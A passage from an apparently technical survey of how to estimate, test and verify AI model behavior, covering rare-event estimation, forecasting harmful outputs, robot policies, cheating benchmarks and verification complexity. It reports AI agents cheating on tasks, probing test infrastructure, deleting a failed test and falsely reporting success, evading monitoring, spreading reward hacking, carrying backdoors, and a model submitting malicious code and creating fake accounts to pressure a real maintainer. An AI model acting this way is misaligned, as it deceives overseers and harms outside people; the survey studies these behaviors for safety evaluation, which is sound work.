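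The importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find input tokens that make the target token more likely. An alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't require finding an input that produces the target token. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The share of these that would produce the target token is the estimate of its probability.

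Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But the scoring rule was undefined for estimates of zero, which many methods often produced, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the searches through inputs frequently found no witness and returned zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

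Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare token in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that pass a threshold for closeness to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with the extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

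These experiments give little evidence about large models. The networks were tiny, the behavior was a single token, and in all eight distributions the tokens were independent, unlike the words in a real prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to complete responses, but for a given query. It steers the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from the steered model and reweights the results. This estimates how often the original model would answer that query with a response a judge considers harmful. Estimating how often harmful responses occur in use would also require knowing how often users send such queries.

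### Forecasting from queries that mostly fail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines the two levels. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a sampled response shows the behavior. A developer can measure this probability for a few hundred queries, then extrapolate to the highest value to expect among many more.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. For large n, −log(−log Q(n)) tends to grow linearly with log n, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

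For example, suppose one query in 100 has more than a 0.1% probability of eliciting the behavior, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1% probability. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in 10,000 exceeds 4.6% and one in 100,000 exceeds 13%. The developer can thus anticipate queries that often elicit the behavior without having seen one.

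Running many queries can also elicit a behavior that each one is unlikely to produce. If 100,000 independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, the behavior was one specific harmful sentence, because its probability is easy to compute. In a smaller test, which sampled responses and checked them for keywords, about three-quarters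 of the predictions were correct about whether any query would elicit the behavior with a probability above 50%.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, a language model following a fixed instruction. Real users change their queries when something stops working, and Jones and colleagues did not test this. The method seems most useful for judging whether a behavior absent from a small trial is likely to appear in a larger one with the same kind of users.

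### Unnatural witnesses and mistaken judges

An optimized search can find a witness that would never come up in practice. The prior is meant to prevent this, but natural wording isn't enough. For example, a request to repeat a threatening sentence is natural, yet a model that complies shows only that it follows instructions. Such a witness still proves that the model can produce the sentence, which matters if the developer wanted it never to do so, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would threaten anyone unprompted.

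*Instrumental Choices* (2026) warns that an AI agent may act differently when it recognizes a test, and that in a role-play it can be unclear whether the model is showing its own tendencies or a character's. Adding detail to a scenario doesn't necessarily help, since the details may themselves reveal the test.

Judges introduce errors of their own. Li and colleagues present one example, about the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, as an elicited hallucination. The investigator wrote a first-person horror passage and the target continued it, so a reader would probably call the result fiction. The judge in these experiments was the same model as the target, and Li and colleagues report that some investigators learned to exploit judges' mistakes.

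Repeated attempts make such mistakes more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of responses, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false success in 25 attempts is 22%. The problem is worse for rare behaviors. If only 10 of 100,000 random responses show a behavior, this judge would wrongly flag about 1,000 others. People can read the flagged responses and discard the false ones, but they usually don't see the responses that the judge wrongly rejects.

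### When a search finds nothing

A random search that finds nothing still puts an upper bound on how often the behavior occurs. If 10,000 prompts drawn independently from ordinary use never elicit it, its rate on such prompts is below about one in 2,200 with 99% confidence, assuming the judge misses nothing. An optimized search of the same length gives no such bound, because its prompts don't come from ordinary use. It may have tried the most suspicious inputs or spent all 10,000 attempts on variations of one bad idea. A variational lower bound doesn't help either, because a low value can mean that the behavior is rare or that the investigator is poor.

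Wu and Hilton give an extreme example based on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt has one particular code. Any search for such a prompt would fail, but someone who had picked that code by computing it from a prompt they chose could trigger the behavior at will.

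How strongly a failed search suggests that a behavior is absent depends on how likely the search was to find it if it existed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator found a deliberately hidden goal in 13% of runs, and that pooling many runs raised this to 42%. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a goal, one failed run should lower that estimate only to about 47%, and a failed pooled search to about 37%.

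You can test whether a search is able to find a behavior by running it on a model known to have that behavior. Booth and colleagues did this when Bayes-TrEx rarely found sharp, realistic digits for which their classifier gave ambiguous predictions. Either the sampler couldn't find such images or the classifier almost never gave ambiguous predictions on them. They trained a second classifier to give ambiguous predictions for every digit and ran the same search again. It succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried, so they concluded that the first classifier was rarely ambiguous on such images. The test made this explanation much more likely, but it didn't prove that the sampler would find ambiguous images if they were rare.

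## Describing what general-purpose models do under stated conditions

Forward queries are also harder to answer for general-purpose models than for small controllers. A solver can sometimes prove what a small controller does throughout a region of inputs, but nobody can do this for a language model on a long task or a robot that follows written instructions. Regions for these models are described in phrases like "the user asks for something impossible", which nobody knows how to write as inequalities on the input. Testers instead write a set of scenarios that fit the description and run the model on them.

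The answer is then a rate. Let D be the way of choosing scenarios, and p(Q | x) the probability that the model shows behavior Q in scenario x. The rule becomes "on scenarios from D, the model does Q in a share r of runs", where

r = E[p(Q | x)]

This rate is the rule's purity, weighted by D. A rate of 30% can mean that the model always does Q in three scenarios out of ten, or that it does Q in three runs out of ten in every scenario.

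### Robots without a usable instruction

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what such policies do when the instruction gives them nothing to carry out. They used a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Every condition used the same 200 starting arrangements of objects and the same random seeds, so any difference in the results came from the instruction.

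The instructions included an empty string, "do something", "xxx", requests for objects that weren't in the kitchen, and impossible actions such as "eat the cream cheese". The right response to all of these is to hold still. Jang and colleagues counted an episode as holding still only if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

All six checkpoints tested (saved versions of trained models) moved the robot in every episode when given the empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks.

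| Checkpoint | Ordinary instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned by the researchers) | 94.0% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (official) | 96.5% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

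SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but it still moved every time. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes.

Jang and colleagues tested the impossible actions on only the two GR00T checkpoints. Neither held still in any of its 200 episodes, and they completed some task in 61% and 73% of them. When the instruction named a different task from the one the scene was arranged for, they completed the named task in 92% and 96% of episodes. For these two checkpoints, the instruction determines which task the arm does but not whether it starts moving. This is a useful part of a behavioral specification, but the evidence comes from only one simulated kitchen.

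The result also depended on how the researchers defined the behavior. With an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of episodes. The standard score for this kitchen counts only the task that each arrangement was made for. By that score, the model succeeded in 6.5% of the same episodes, which makes the robot look as if it does very little.

Even the stated condition needs checking. One software library replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." by default, so a tester who leaves the instruction blank may be testing how the model behaves with that default instruction.

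### What an average over scenarios hides

Many published batteries combine different scenarios into one figure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models with published scores, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example of cheating, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

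The 25 scenario rates behind Gemini 3.8 Flash's average must add up to 15.7. No single rate can exceed 1, so the model cheated at least sometimes in 16 or more scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates add up to 0.2, so it may have cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, or very rarely in many of them. The difference would matter to a company whose work resembles that one scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each of its 11 environments, which narrows the possibilities. But it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders can't read the exact conditions.

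The number of scenarios also limits precision. Suppose a model always cheats in 5 of 25 scenarios and never in the other 20. Its average is 20%, and repeating each scenario a thousand times won't change that. A new set of 25 similar scenarios could give a different figure, because the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or 8 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking could be due to the choice of scenarios. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large for that.

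Averages over models can mislead too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three different prompts. The plain prompt did not mention cheating, and the strictest one listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. His overall measure of cheating fell from 33.0% under the plain prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, but it rose in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online toward probing the test infrastructure. He ran each combination of model, exercise and prompt once, for 1,518 runs in total. Some of the four increases may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt, but "a strict prompt reduces cheating" is at best true of the average model.

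The same study found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the plain prompt, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit that Kouremetis cites. The audits may have covered different models and prompts, and their results depend on what the reviewers can detect. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its own cheating figures show what its transcript-reading tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

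Like Petri's transcripts, these rates don't predict how often users will encounter the behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Real sessions give a better estimate of how often current users encounter such behavior, but little evidence about situations that users haven't yet created.

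### Rules that another model writes

A battery tests conditions that its makers chose, but one can also give a language model a record of choices and ask it to propose the rules behind them, much as a tree-learning algorithm does for a control policy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does this for preference data, where each entry records two replies to a prompt and which one an annotator preferred. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices, such as "prefer the shorter reply". The method then clusters similar principles, tests how well each one helps a model reconstruct the recorded choices, and keeps the best in a list called a constitution.

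The aim is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

agreement(p₀, p_M(c))

Here p₀ is the list of original choices, and p_M(c) is the list of choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match, so it is the fidelity of a surrogate. If the annotator was a model, such as one that grades other models' replies, the constitution is an attempt at a behavioral specification of that model.

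The surrogate here is M together with the principles, and M tends toward certain choices even without them. Suppose M matches 65% of the choices with no principles and 70% with a constitution. Most of the agreement then comes from M. A fair test compares the two figures on pairs not used to write the principles.

Principles can also conflict, as in a list of three: prefer the shorter reply, prefer the one that cites a source, and prefer the more polite one. If reply A is shorter but reply B is more polite and cites a source, a majority vote picks B. A language model given the same list may give length the most weight and pick A. The Prolog programs from the section on control policies avoided this problem because their clauses had a fixed order.

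In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) kept the principles fixed and compared a majority vote with a language model acting as judge. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs. Two coin flips would agree on 50%, so the principles leave a large part of the decision open. The disagreement also limits accuracy, because when the methods differ on a pair, only one can match the original choice. If both always choose, 27% disagreement means that their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%, however good the principles are.

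Changing the model also changed the result. Votes agreed 73% of the time across different models, and even within the same model they agreed only 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that one should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. They also found that scores for individual principles only partly predict how well the whole list reconstructs the choices. Such a list is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a model but a poor final statement of its behavior. For example, the hypothesis that a model prefers shorter replies is easy to test by giving it pairs that differ mainly in length.

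### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to get a rule is to ask the model what it does, and there is some evidence that the answers can be informative. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behavior in the training data. The models could then describe it when asked. Some could also report that they had a backdoor, a behavior that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. In a behavioral specification, the trigger is the rule's region, so an auditor would learn that the rule exists but not when it applies.

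An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is a reason for more caution. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

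During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. One explanation is that it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with a set of forward queries:

1. They took the run at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it summarized, as happens routinely in long tasks.
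2. They added up to 16 edits to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the responses to its commands, so that nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

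The model's answers changed as expected. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In this scenario, the evidence supports the rule that an explicit prohibition usually stops the attack, while information about who the target is does not. Nobody would have learned this rule from the model's answers. The rule is limited because a real operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions, where it might work better than in a summary, and because the model sometimes considers that its surroundings might be simulated.

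Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would cause real harm. A reader who sees such an answer will naturally expect the model to refrain. But the questions were about harm and scope, so the answers weren't strictly predictions of what the model would do. A model could call an attack harmful and still carry it out without contradicting itself.

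The wording and timing of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often the further it got into the task, even without new evidence. Some of its arguments were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

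Models can misdescribe their behavior even when asked about it afterwards. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. When testers later asked five of the models about it, the models said that what they had done was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model's description of itself is therefore best treated, like a rule from a surrogate, as a claim to test by running the model.

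### Conditions that nobody named

All three methods produce rules in words, and a rule can use only the conditions that somebody, or some model, thought to put into words. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a battery of 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which an agent could attack an outside party to reach its goal. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code was:

| Model | Attempted delivery |
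|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 was among the models that frequently attacked outsiders in the replay of the incident, although the battery alone would support the description "GPT-5.5 doesn't attack outsiders during hacking exercises." The replay started from a summary in which Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack, while the battery started from a record of failed attempts. The description probably needs to state whether an attack is already under way, because "during hacking exercises" covers both cases.

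Other agents' behavior can matter just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing each agent alone can't reveal this effect, however many scenarios the battery contains.

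A stated condition can also fit every tested case and still differ from the condition the policy responds to. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or a random string. In 1,800 episodes with an empty string, "do something" or "xxx", the three resulting checkpoints never completed a task. A tester could have concluded that the policy "completes nothing when there is no task it can carry out". But when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the same checkpoints completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as without the fine-tuning. They had apparently learned to recognize text that doesn't look like a task.

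Testers can read transcripts to find conditions that a battery's makers overlooked. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 exercises, the reason given in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For Opus 5, the reason was usually scope or harm. This suggests that Mythos 5 would attack even more often if accounts were easy to create. Testers need to check this by removing the obstacle and running the exercises again, because the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the action. The robot policies output only movements, so testers had no written reasoning to draw on when they thought of asking one to eat the cream cheese.

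## Which direction scales

A computer can run a small controller in one state almost instantly, but listing every state in which the controller takes a given action can take hours. The time needed depends mainly on how much the answer has to contain, and the direction of the query has little to do with it. As shown earlier, checking a rule and searching for an exception to it are the same problem, although the first is a forward query and the second an inverse query.

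| What a method returns | Worst-case cost for a ReLU network |
|---|---|
| The action in one state | One run |
| The share of a region that shows the behavior, within a fixed margin | A number of runs that doesn't depend on the network |
| Whether any state in a region shows the behavior | NP-complete |
| Whether a rule holds throughout its region | coNP-complete |
| The exact number of states that show the behavior | #P-complete |
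| A list of all these states | #P-hard |

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Unless P = NP, every algorithm for the problems in the last four rows has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

### Why one exception can be hard to find

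*Reluplex* stated the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

One half of the argument shows that every "yes" answer has a short proof, namely a list of which neurons are on and which are off. With the list fixed, the network is linear, so finding a matching input is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The input itself seems a more natural proof, but one would first have to show that its coordinates don't need too many digits.

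The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each yes (1) or no (0), and two conditions must hold: "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c". A network can compute the two conditions as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

Each formula gives 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so their sum is 2 exactly when the puzzle is solved. Asking whether any input produces a 2 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

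But a network also accepts fractions. If a, b and c are all ½, both formulas give 1, and the same trick would appear to solve every puzzle of this kind, including the impossible ones. Sälzer and Lange therefore add an output for each variable,

ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½

and require it to be 0, which happens only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The corresponding part of the original proof let fractions through.

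Translating a puzzle into a network this way is quick, so a fast method for finding exceptions in any network would also quickly solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange show that finding exceptions stays NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

Certifying a rule means showing that no exception exists. This is the complement of deciding whether an exception exists, so it is coNP-complete. Any false rule has a short disproof, namely an exception to it, but unless NP = coNP, some true rules have no short proof.

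These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. With 20 ReLUs, one has to solve at most about a million linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

### Counting and listing

In the 3SAT construction, each solution corresponds to exactly one input, so counting the inputs that show the behavior also counts the solutions, which is the standard #P-complete problem. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses this correspondence to prove that counting a network's exceptions is #P-complete. The paper assumes inputs with a limited number of digits, since a continuous region usually contains either no exceptions or infinitely many. Listing all the exceptions is at least as hard, because anyone who has the list can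 count it.

They also built an exact counter, which calls a verifier on a region and keeps halving the region until each part contains only exceptions or none. For networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, it took 196 to 234 minutes. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, cuts the region so that each part contains about half of the exceptions found by sampling, and keeps one part at random. It repeats this until it can count the remaining exceptions exactly, then scales up the count to estimate the share of exceptions in the whole region. A single estimate could be far too high, so the method multiplies each one by 2^−0.02 and keeps the lowest of 350. The average estimate is 2^−0.02 times the true share, so by Markov's inequality each estimate exceeds the true share with probability at most 2^−0.02. All 350 do so with probability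 at most 2^−7, so the lowest is a lower bound with 99% confidence. Running the method on the opposite behavior gives an upper bound.

Plain sampling would probably have done better in these tests. In one network, exceptions made up 20.8% of the region, and after 42 minutes CountingProVe put the share between 19.7% and 22.6%. Ten thousand random states would give an interval about two percentage points wide with similar confidence, in far less time.

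Sampling avoids the hardness result because it only estimates the share within a fixed margin. It can't reliably distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in a trillion. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true count would have to distinguish them, since twice zero is still zero. Computing such an estimate is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether an exception exists.

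### When one success is enough

A common argument for inverse search is that the searcher needs only one success, while a rule has to hold everywhere. This is an advantage if queries take little compute, if failed attempts show where to look next, or if the behavior is common enough to find without that guidance.

Querying a small controller takes little compute, but a single query to an AI agent can require running a 50-turn task and having a judge read the transcript, so a few thousand queries is already a large budget.

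Without guidance, finding a rare misbehavior can require testing nearly every input. Suppose a policy misbehaves only after one sequence of 40 yes/no signals and behaves identically after all others. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that finding such a sequence of n signals can take 2^n − 1 queries, because each query that doesn't trigger the misbehavior rules out only one sequence. For 40 signals, this is about 1.1 trillion queries, which would take 13 days at a million per second. At the same rate, 60 signals would take more than 36,000 years.

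Suppose the policy also outputs the number of correct signals. The searcher can try any sequence, then change one signal at a time and see whether the number rises or falls. For 40 signals, this takes 41 queries. The behavior is just as rare as before, so rarity alone doesn't make a search need many queries.

Li and colleagues' investigators had this kind of guidance when they looked for prompts that elicit a fixed string, because the probability a language model assigns to the string can rise long before the model produces it. Gradient search on the braking network had no such guidance in the earlier counterfactual example, where both neurons were off.

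A random search needs about 4.6/p runs for a 99% chance of finding a behavior that occurs with probability p. Someone who has the weights might be able to read the 40 signals directly from them instead. But having the weights doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because the 3SAT result holds even when the solver has them.

The argument also covers only searches that succeed. If the policy never shows the behavior, the searcher needs a proof of the coNP-complete kind.

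### When sampling is enough

The corresponding argument for forward queries is that relatively few samples can support a rule, however large the network. The arithmetic is sound, since 459 samples without an exception are enough to certify a purity of 99% for a network of any size.

This assumes that someone can draw random states from the rule's region. That is easy when the region is defined by ranges of gaps and speeds. It is harder for a region such as "the user asks for something impossible", where a person or another model has to write the samples. The certificate then applies only to the kinds of samples that writer tends to produce. Drawing from a larger set and discarding states outside the region helps only if the region isn't too small. If one in a million draws lands in the region, getting 459 usable samples takes about 459 million draws.

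A certificate of 99% purity also becomes weaker as the number of inputs grows. In a square region, a square with 1% of the area is a tenth as wide. With 22 inputs, as in the navigation robot, a box with 1% of the volume is 81% as wide in every direction, because 0.81^22 ≈ 0.01. A rule that is 99% pure could therefore fail at every point of a box that spans most of each input's range.

Finally, a specification may need very many rules. Cutting eight inputs into ten intervals each gives 100 million boxes. Certifying all of them at 99% purity, with at most a 1% chance of any mistake, takes about 2,300 samples per box, or 230 billion runs. With twenty inputs, the number of samples per box roughly doubles, but there are 10^20 boxes. Decision trees avoid most of this work when the behavior is the same across large regions, so the number of runs needed depends on how complicated the policy is as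 well as on how many inputs it has.

### Growth with inputs, neurons and time

The number of inputs and the number of neurons have the greatest effect when both are large. The VCAS networks, with three varying inputs and a layer of 21 neurons, can have at most 1,562 linear pieces. Doubling the layer to 42 neurons raises this limit to 12,384, and also increasing the inputs to ten raises it to about two billion.

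Marzari and colleagues' survey of policy verification compares the running times of current tools. Many perform similarly on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but they differ on other reinforcement learning tasks, where tools that propagate bounds through the network outperform exact solvers as the number of rules to check increases.

Proofs about a policy that acts in a loop also have to cover many decisions. If a proof uses one copy of the network per step, 64 neurons become 640 over ten steps, and the number of on/off patterns rises from 2^64 to 2^640. Bounding the reachable states one step at a time takes less computation, but the errors accumulate. If each step makes a two-dimensional set 5% too wide in both directions, its area is about seven times too large after 20 steps.

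Some rules describe an order of events, such as "the robot visits the charger before it enters the warehouse". To check such a rule, methods translate it into an automaton that tracks which events have happened, then combine the automaton with a model of the policy and its surroundings. According to the survey, the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system.

The computation needed for simulation grows much more slowly. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second, and a tester wants 99% confidence that at least 99% of one-hour drives contain no failure. This takes 459 simulated drives without a failure, or 16.5 million decisions. Two-hour drives would take twice as many decisions. However, the tester needs a simulator that resembles the road closely enough.

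Control theory offers a way to prove safety without looking more than one step ahead. A *barrier function* gives each state a number, which is negative for every dangerous state. If every step from a state at or above zero leads to another such state, a system that starts in one never reaches danger, however long it runs. Such a function is hard to find, and when another neural network supplies it, that network needs verification too. The survey therefore concludes that this approach shifts the work of verification without removing it.

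### Memory and transformers

For a policy with memory, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10^20 histories of 20 steps. A recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed size, so a method can try to analyze hidden states instead. But dividing each of 50 numbers in the hidden state into just two intervals gives 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. The method also still has the problem, described earlier, of telling which combinations a real history could produce.

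Teams of agents make the problem harder still, because the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. According to the survey, agents that act only on their own observations and memory can be checked separately and in parallel. The survey leaves open when these separate checks are enough to guarantee that the whole team is safe.

According to the survey, transformers, the architecture behind most language models, add two obstacles. The first is that their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, then apply softmax, which contains exponentials. Fixing which neurons are on no longer makes the network linear, so the exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply. Bounds are still possible, but only one entry in the survey's table of tools covers transformers, and it is listed as not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

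The other obstacle is that a transformer doesn't summarize its history in a fixed-size hidden state that could be divided into intervals. It attends to the whole sequence at each step, and the sequence can vary in length, so a proof about sequences of 100 tokens doesn't extend to sequences of 101.

Sampling avoids both obstacles, because it only has to run the model.

### Alternating the two directions

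Learning theory has a precise result about combining forward and inverse queries for *finite automata*, which are policies with a small memory. An automaton is always in one of a few internal states, and each incoming signal moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. The current state determines whether the automaton shows the behavior.

A learner can ask two kinds of questions. In a *membership query*, which is a forward query, the learner asks whether the automaton shows the behavior after a single sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or returns an exception, a sequence on which the proposal is wrong. This is an inverse query for the behavior "differs from the proposal".

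Membership queries alone cannot identify an automaton, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. If the number of states is limited, finitely many queries are enough, but the number can still be very large. An automaton that responds to only one sequence of 40 yes/no signals needs just 42 states, but finding that sequence can take a trillion queries.

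A learner can eventually succeed with equivalence queries alone by proposing every automaton in turn. But *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that no method using only these queries can always finish in polynomial time. In the proof, the teacher answers each proposal with a counterexample that rules out very few of the remaining candidates. For example, if the learner proposes "it responds only to sequence w", the teacher can answer that it doesn't respond to w, which eliminates one candidate. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption, but it does require every proposal to be a finite automaton of reasonable size.

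With both kinds of query, Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987 finishes in polynomial time. Suppose a cruise control receives the signals "press" and "wait", and each press turns it on or off. L* would learn it as follows:

1. Ask what the control does before any signal. It is off. Name this internal state A.
2. Ask about "wait" and "press". After "wait" the control is still off, so L* assumes for now that it is in A. After "press" it is on, so it must be in a different state, B.
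3. Ask about "press, wait" and "press, press". The control is on after the first sequence and off after the second, so L* assumes that waiting in B leads to B and pressing leads to A.
4. Propose this two-state automaton. The teacher confirms it.

This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. The five membership answers are also consistent with a control that jams after its hundredth press, and only the equivalence query rules that out.

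L* uses an exception to correct a wrong proposal. Suppose the control turns on at the second press, turns off at the third and then repeats this cycle. It is off at the start, after "wait" and after "press", so L* first proposes an automaton with one state that is always off. The teacher returns the exception "press, press". L* then finds that one more press turns the control on after a first press but not at the start, so these must be different states. It adds "one more press" to the tests it applies to every sequence, which reveals a third state, and its next proposal is correct.

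*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, derives how many queries L* needs. For an automaton with m states and k signals, it needs at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + k) + m·log₂ n membership queries, where n is the length of the longest exception. With ten states, three signals and exceptions of up to 50 signals, that is at most 10 equivalence queries and about 460 membership queries, although there are 10^30 ways to connect the states.

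The combination also works for rules about single states, such as those of the car that brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and near, or when the driver presses the pedal. A learner first proposes that the car never brakes and receives an exception in which a pedestrian is ahead and near, and it is dark. The learner then removes one fact at a time and checks whether the car still brakes. The car still brakes without the darkness, but not if either of the other two facts is removed, which gives the rule "pedestrian and near". The next exception yields the rule about the pedal, and the third proposal is correct.

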